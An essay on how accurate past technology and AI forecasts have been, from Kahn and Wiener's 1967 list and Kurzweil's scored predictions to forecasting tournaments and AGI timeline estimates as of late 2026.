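In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 using ratings from eight experts, who independently graded each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was at least the second-best grade, defined as a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of the items met this standard. The experts gave some of their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

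*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields. Albright attributed the difference to computers and communications already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

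Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser therefore infers that they gave each item on the first list a chance above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of those items a 45% chance would have been about right. The second list included "true" artificial intelligence and practical fusion, neither of which arrived by 2000.

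### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's span. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, while experts forecast the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

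This would suggest a convenient division of labour for AGI, with experts judging whether it is possible and trends supplying the date. But a follow-up study with the same 30% rule points the other way on the first half. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents and managed to check 435 of them. Leaving out 12 outliers and two methods with very few forecasts, the counts give these rates:

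| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Experts came last on both measures. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, while half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population is easier to forecast because it changes slowly, and most of the people who will be adults in 20 years have already been born or soon will be. The differences in the table therefore reflect the difficulty of the subjects as well as the methods used.

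The experts' forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, less than the 21% Mullins estimated for random guesses. The statistical test showed only that this shortfall could have been due to chance, so Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing doesn't follow for the experts.

Mullins also found that events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. But this covers only the 236 or so forecasts whose events have happened, because the error in years can't be measured until then. A 1975 forecast that fusion plants would be running by 2000, for example, adds nothing to the average error, because there are still no fusion plants. Any of the missing events that do happen will be late, so the full record leans towards forecasts that were too early. Planners push back their dates for railways, and Mullins's finding is not a good reason for AGI forecasters to do otherwise.

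In Mullins's sample, longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The scoring rule accounts for some of this, because it gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a 30-year forecast an 18-year window. A 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive in 2056 would count as successful if AGI arrived anywhere from 2047 to 2065.

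### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to score them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about handling information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical equipment, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

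The scientists gave full marks if any advanced country had a tested system, a company offered one for sale, or anyone was using one experimentally. This rule is sensible for an army that wants to know what an enemy could build, but it is much easier to satisfy than one that requires wide adoption. Kott and Perconti had also dropped statements that were too vague to check, but they kept some that contradicted each other. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns in the air or on the ground. If nobody builds one, that pair scores 50% however little either author knew.

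They acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they did not count important technologies nobody had forecast. Under this method, failing to mention the chain reaction would not count as an error, so the results would leave out the mistakes that worried Ord and Yudkowsky.

Computing forecasts succeeded more often than those in other fields in Albright's study, and Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots. This higher success rate may not apply to AGI forecasts, because the computing forecasts that experts rated most highly in Kahn and Wiener's list were about cheaper and more widespread versions of machines that already existed. "True" artificial intelligence was also a forecast about computers, but it required something that nobody knew how to build.

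### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil, whose extrapolations of computing power appeared earlier, has the most closely examined record of any futurist. In 2010 Kurzweil, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning a year or two out, which makes 86%. Other people have reached very different figures:

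| Scorer | Predictions | Accepted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 about 2009 | correct or essentially correct | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | true or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group, 2013 | the same 172 | true or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | true or weakly true | about 24% |
| Dan Luu | 59 with various dates | true as written | 7% |

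The two 2013 results come from Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*. The last comes from the programmer and essayist Luu, who scored a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of the 86% figure. That list covers several decades, so the most famous pair of numbers, 86% and 7%, are for different sets of predictions.

Even the number of predictions in one chapter is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another of Kurzweil's self-assessments, in which he counted 102 of 108 predictions as right or essentially right. One of Armstrong's volunteers gave an example of how the count affects the score. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and the volunteer marked the first false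 and the second true. Under this method, a forecaster can score 50% by wrongly predicting a revolution and adding that it won't have reached most places yet.

Scorers also disagree about near misses. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that his forecast of self-driving cars by 2009 had failed but was "not completely wrong", because experimental ones existed. The forecast might have passed under the rule Kott and Perconti used for weapons, but Luu gives no credit to a prediction of routine use if the technology exists only as a prototype.

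The result also depends on how scorers combine ratings. In the 2020 exercise, about 12% of individual ratings were "true". Luu objects to this figure because volunteers chose which predictions to rate, and prefers to average the ratings for each prediction, which rounds only 3 of the 105 predictions to "true". The objection is fair, but averaging has its own bias, because a few dissenters can pull a prediction away from either end of the scale. The share of "false" therefore falls too, from about half of the individual ratings to 32 of the 105 predictions.

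None of these choices justifies the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. His 20-year forecasts did worse than his ten-year forecasts, and every outside group scored him between 7% and 42%. That range is far too wide to use as a base rate.

### Three science-fiction writers

Luu gave low scores to two other futurists, the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and the business futurist Patrick Dixon (10%). Luu found that they relied on a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, and knew little about the fields they discussed. The programmer Steve Yegge, who made predictions about his own industry, scored 50%. Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so Yegge's higher score is partly a result of how he was selected.

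Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters whom nobody had picked for being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Rate without the third group | Rate if the third group counts as wrong |
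|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb also rated predictions for difficulty. On the hard ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

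Near misses change the scores by only four to nine percentage points (last column), so they can't explain why Asimov did so much better than Kurzweil. Deadlines probably matter more. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, and Arb gave each undated one the average time span of that writer's dated predictions. An undated forecast therefore had decades to come true, while Kurzweil's had 10 or 20 years. Luu also thinks some of the predictions Arb marked correct are not predictions at all, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

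Scorers can also wrongly dismiss forecasts that came true. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) admits to often smirking at a claim from the 1950s before realising that it had come true under another name. Leech concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky argues that even a record like Asimov's, who got about half of his hard predictions right with little effort, is good enough for people to take careful forecasts about AI seriously. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the distant future is unknowable. But it is no reason to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a particular date, because Asimov's correct predictions were mostly about much smaller changes.

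### Missing odds and missing baselines

Muehlhauser searched for studies like these in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, for example, was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them.

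The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which is a deeper problem. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a bad one for someone who gave each 90%. We can rarely tell how hard the predictions were either, because nobody asked ordinary people the same questions at the time. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, did not find its random-guess baseline convincing.

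A forecaster's success rate depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. By his own count, reported by Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Someone who had bet every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive in the next 12 months would also have a perfect record, and would keep it until the year AGI arrived.

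Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because no one planned to check. Few studies can show why one method beat another, since different people used different methods on different questions. It's also unclear how closely old forecasts resemble the ones people want to make now, which is the reference class problem applied to forecasts instead of technologies.

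### Early predictions about AI

Some of AI's founders made predictions precise enough to check. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Neither prediction came true by its deadline, which was 1985 for Simon and, on most readings of "generation", the 1990s for Minsky.

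Both men had been at the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, whose organisers had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses that proposal as a case of expert overconfidence. It gives a more favourable assessment of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who correctly argued in 1965 that the field's methods would soon stall.

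A forecast can be wrong about the date but right about the outcome. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Not all early researchers were as optimistic as Simon. When Donald Michie polled several dozen British and American computer scientists in 1972, they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level AI.

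*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyses the largest collection of such predictions. Of the collection's 257 statements about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed, which suggested that expertise did not make these predictions more accurate.

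The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and counted a prediction as an expert's only if the justification was "expert authority". An expert who argued from a model would have been counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

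When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, it found that AGI researchers tended to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. It also found that public statements gave somewhat earlier dates than surveys, which would make sense if people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them. The pattern of predicting AGI about 20 years ahead remained after the correction, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar spreads.

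### "They were wrong before"

Many people infer from this record that today's AGI forecasts will fail as well. An invented example shows what is wrong with the inference. Suppose that every year from 1956 to 2026 someone predicted AGI within 20 years. By the end of 2026, 51 of these predictions have come due and all 51 have failed. Now consider two possible futures:

| | AGI arrives in 2030 | AGI arrives in 2130 |
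|---|---|---|
| Predictions that have failed by the end of 2026 | 51 of 51 | 51 of 51 |
| Predictions still open | 20 | 20 |
| Open predictions that will come true | 17 | 0 |

The record is the same in both cases. As long as AGI doesn't exist, every prediction of its arrival that has come due must be wrong, just as every dated prediction of powered flight that had come due by 1902 was wrong. The 51 failures all reflect the same fact, that AGI has not arrived yet, so they are not 51 separate pieces of evidence. Davidson's calculation already includes that fact. Someone who lowers Davidson's 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 because Simon and Minsky were wrong is counting the same years twice.

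The record is a reason to distrust experts' confidence. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and they felt sure. A forecast today that relies mainly on how close AGI feels to the people building it deserves the same skepticism as theirs. A forecast based on measured performance deserves less, since Simon had nothing like METR's time horizons to extrapolate. It could still be wrong, but it would have to be for a different reason, such as a trend that stops or tasks that don't represent the rest of human work.

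### Testing analogy itself

Few of the forecasters scored in these studies said whether they had reasoned from past cases. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (no relation to Stuart Armstrong) tested analogy directly in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a company takeover and a quarrel between countries over water, and asked them to predict which of several listed decisions the parties had made.

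One group simply used their judgement. The other followed a fixed procedure:

1. List as many similar past conflicts as possible.
2. Rate how similar each one is to the conflict in question.
3. Say which of the listed decisions each past outcome corresponds to.

The researchers then made the forecast themselves by taking the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar. This stopped experts from finding a good analogy and then dismissing it.

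| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Having experts work together did not help. The 60% figure is the most encouraging but also the least secure, because experts were not assigned to that group at random. People who could recall several similar disputes, and had taken part in one, may simply have understood disputes better. Role-playing also worked. In Green's related experiments, students who acted out the parties' roles predicted 62% of decisions correctly by working through the details of the case.

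The experiments support careful analogies over casual ones, but conflicts are much easier to forecast by analogy than AGI. Pay disputes, for example, are common and end in one of a few familiar ways, and an expert may have sat through a dozen. A forecaster of AGI has to choose a date from an open-ended range, and nobody has direct experience of a comparable invention. People usually name cases such as the genome, the aeroplane and the electric motor, which they have read about because these cases became famous.

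The procedure would still improve the usual argument from history, because it would keep forecasters from picking an analogy to fit the answer. A forecaster could list cases before looking up how long they took, include goals that researchers never reached, and commit in advance to a rule for turning the list into a date. Green and Armstrong's results don't show that the date would be accurate.

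## Forecasting tournaments: outside-view forecasters against AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Forecasting tournaments supply the probabilities and baselines that most old technology forecasts lacked. Participants give probabilities for events with clear deadlines, several groups answer the same questions, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Two recent projects of this kind included questions about AI, and enough of those questions have resolved to compare superforecasters with people who study AI for a living.

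### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams, each of which wrote up its members' main arguments. As Hadshar explains in an analysis written with the institute, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

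For AGI the organisers used a stand-in: would the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, affirm by a given year that AGI exists? The median answers were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about 30 superforecasters answered this question, along with at most 15 experts, five of whom specialised in AI. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

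The wording mattered here as much as in the surveys of researchers. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would. In it, 78 of the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 21% that the smaller group had given for 2050. Either the definition or the larger group brought the number down.

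By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
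| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four questions are about the same kind of AI system, and a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, would produce all four results. Treated as one question, they favour the experts by a factor of about three. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would show that the experts gave the four results together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be nearly conclusive evidence against the superforecasters.

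Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, but superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

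The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The success of the "no change" rule on those questions is therefore weak evidence that it would work for AI.

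### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a fixed group of people new questions about AI every month and will run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. There are also 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

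Many of the questions are about a public measure, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. For the others, panellists predict what the panel itself will conclude. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days.

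The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a forecaster who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid", and that those panellists would be wrong, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording. The figure in the original report is a predicted vote share.

AGI came up in the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave AGI the same 80% chance of arriving before 2100 as the median expert did and, if it came, expected it in 2047, three years before the experts' 2050, Forecasting Research Institute reports. Multiplying 80% by one half gives a rough overall probability to set beside the 2022 figures:

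| | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% by 2050 | about 40% by 2047 |
| Experts | 46% by 2050 | about 40% by 2050 |

The gap between the groups has closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Their probability that AGI will arrive this century has barely changed (75% then, 80% now), but they now expect it much earlier. The comparison is loose because the people and definitions differ and the 2022 expert figure comes from few answers.

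### Forecasts against outcomes

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later checked his and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. The table combines results from that review with the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success, instead of the usual 50%.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
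| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of all three groups) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

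The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

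The panel had done somewhat better in 2025. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

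AI researchers had made the same kind of mistake before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs around 2027. In 2023 they moved that date to 2025, although AI could arguably already write such programs in 2023.

Members of the public generally expected even less progress than experts did, predicting less on 71% of the questions where the panel's announcement compares the two groups and more on 21%. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public thought AI would have more or less mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

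A few forecasters came close. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 22 people answered the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* Their last estimate was 42.4%, and the result was 40%. A last estimate can come days before the deadline, though, so this one may not have taken much foresight.

Company leaders erred in the other direction, but by less. Todd suggests that when they predict something in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives them a much worse record, with only one of five settled predictions marked as a hit. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which will tend to be extreme.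 It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as only slightly optimistic, so the two assessments conflict less than they appear to.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development, had one of the best records. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario projected. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

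### What the slower forecasters got right

Most forecasters Todd reviewed, including Todd, thought that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. The median expert on the panel expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. It is too early to judge either the panel's forecast or Amodei's.

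Forecasters' errors were therefore smaller on measures of AI's use than on tests of its abilities. They were off by years on mathematics and by about half a year on revenue, and were roughly right on GDP. People who expected AGI to arrive late and people who expected it to spread slowly could both have predicted an uneventful 2026 for the economy, but the benchmark results support only the second view.

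Even the benchmark results are compatible with a late AGI. Someone who in 2025 expected a FrontierMath score of 30% by now was badly wrong, but could still be right to expect AGI in 2060. The tournament offers little help in judging such a long-range forecast, since participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on humanity's long-term risks. The period was also short, and AI progress during it was unusually fast. In the same contest in the mid-1970s, when funding for AI was collapsing, the forecasters most pessimistic about AI progress would probably have won.

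### Did base rates cause the misses?

The tournament teams used base rates. One team said its members were divided between those who projected from recent trends and those who took "the long view", noting that people had discussed AI for about 75 years and had made many optimistic predictions that failed. Other teams mentioned Kurzweil's record or experts' general tendency to be too hopeful about their own fields. One listed Davidson's 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 among the estimates it had considered.

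But the same documents contain many arguments for slow progress that do not rely on base rates. Teams wrote that AGI would need a scientific breakthrough, that most human behaviour is not recorded in a form AI can learn from, and that one system would struggle to combine several skills. And one argument for an early date did rely on a base rate: AI researchers had often set themselves goals that looked impossible and then reached them within a decade or two.

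The superforecasters' numbers also don't look like the output of a simple historical frequency. They gave AGI a 75% chance by 2100, nearly four times Davidson's figure. In January 2023 Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with strong records, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, against the tournament's 1%. Samotsvety was forecasting a different milestone, a machine that could pass a very demanding Turing test, and had seen ChatGPT. Still, the thirtyfold gap is hard to attribute to forecasting from historical frequencies, a method both groups know well.

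The teams' published arguments are also mostly about AGI, risk and computing, while the measured forecasting errors are about benchmarks. Connecting the arguments to the errors requires assuming that people reasoned about benchmarks the same way they reasoned about those other topics.

At least two of the clearer misses came from an inside-view belief about what language models can do. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so did not expect high scores to lead to discoveries. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes a similar mistake. In 2025 de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville also doubted that they were the right tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge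 of human knowledge. A year later, language models were solving open mathematics problems, and AI programs held half of the top ten places in a leading forecasting competition.

#### Halfway between two trends

The most convincing explanation for the other misses is that forecasters expected a fast trend to slow down. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether it would continue at the new pace or return to the old one. Many of the resulting forecasts were about halfway between what the two paces implied.

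As a simplified example, suppose AI agents could complete one-hour tasks in March 2025, and a forecaster wanted to predict how long a task they could complete 21 months later, in December 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings | Task length in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, doubling every seven months | 3 | 8 hours |
| Halfway | 4.1 | 17 hours |
| New trend, doubling every four months | 5.25 | 38 hours |

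The halfway forecast of 17 hours is too low by a factor of 2.2 if the new trend holds, which would give about 38 hours, and too high by the same factor if the old trend returns, which would give about eight. It is a reasonable hedge for someone who must name a single number, but a narrow range around it would miss both outcomes. A forecaster would do better to say that the answer is probably near eight hours or near 38.

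This is the correction that Kahneman and Tversky recommended, with the old trend as the class average and ρ set at one half:

3 + 0.5 × (5.25 − 3) = 4.1 doublings

So the outside view contributed to these misses through its rule for handling forecasts that look extreme, rather than through a count of past inventions.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow by 6 to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, while Epoch AI was assuming 34 to 91%. One team argued against extending the recent increase because it would become "increasingly unsustainable over time". That must be true eventually, but the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and kept growing fast for years after the team wrote this.

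If forecasters pull every estimate towards an ordinary rate of progress, that would also explain the climate results. They expected hydrogen and carbon capture, which had nearly stalled, to speed up, and they expected AI's rapid progress to slow down. If they had simply believed that technology is slow, they would have been right about hydrogen. The pull towards an ordinary rate fits both climate technology and AI, though two fields are not many.

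Forecasters can't tell from the history of other technologies which stretch of a trend to extend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an earlier survey of AI researchers, argued that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular enough over long periods for experts to use similar trends to forecast AI. But the rate at which the cost of sequencing a genome fell changed twice in 15 years, which shows that a new pace can last for most of a decade and then end.

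#### Misread curves and rushed answers

Todd's second mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. Todd came to think that the proportional gain stays roughly steady instead, so the same progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Starting from 2% and gaining 2 points every six months, a model reaches 10% after two years. Doubling every six months, it reaches 32%. Kurzweil had accused the genome project's sceptics of the same error. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then, which is some evidence that the mistakes had made the earlier forecasts less accurate.

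Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Todd calls the August 2025 forecasts "rushed", and panellists face a new set of questions every month. But haste alone should cause errors in both directions, which would mostly cancel out in the median of a large group, and the AI medians were consistently too low. Alexander adds that the best AI forecasting programs, which now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, have also underestimated AI progress, and a program can work on a question for as long as its owners will pay for. Haste may still have played a part if busy people assume by default that things will carry on as usual.

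The forecaster Nuño Sempere had warned about that assumption in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), writing that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-range questions but may be a bad one over decades. The rule failed even on AI questions with deadlines only one to three years away.

Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some forecasting researchers he consulted doubt that there is anything to explain, and one surprise that affected many correlated questions would be forgivable. But forecasters who had fully adjusted after the first surprise should by now have overestimated progress at least once.

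### AGI forecasts in December 2026

The leading forecasts now differ by more than 20 years:

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Prediction markets and computation models | early 2026 | AGI | central estimates in the 2030s |
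| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues publish the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The group's original model started from METR's time horizons and relied on an estimate of how long a horizon would amount to an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they didn't know what horizon this required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

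They preferred a new measure, which was how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. They estimated how long this gain takes to double, then extended the curve until it reached the level of an automated coder. Their forecast dates changed only slightly that month.

The forecasts moved a lot in November, mainly because METR found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now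 the whole group thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

They checked the result in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
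| Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

These methods agree well, but they are not independent, because they draw on overlapping evidence about the recent work of a few companies, especially Anthropic. The faster trend is also only about a year old. Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs showed that errors grow quickly when forecasters project from a short record, and those errors can go either way. The earliest date is weaker still because it comes from the small fraction of runs that happened to match a result that was very unlikely under the model. The authors could not firmly establish why the model was wrong.

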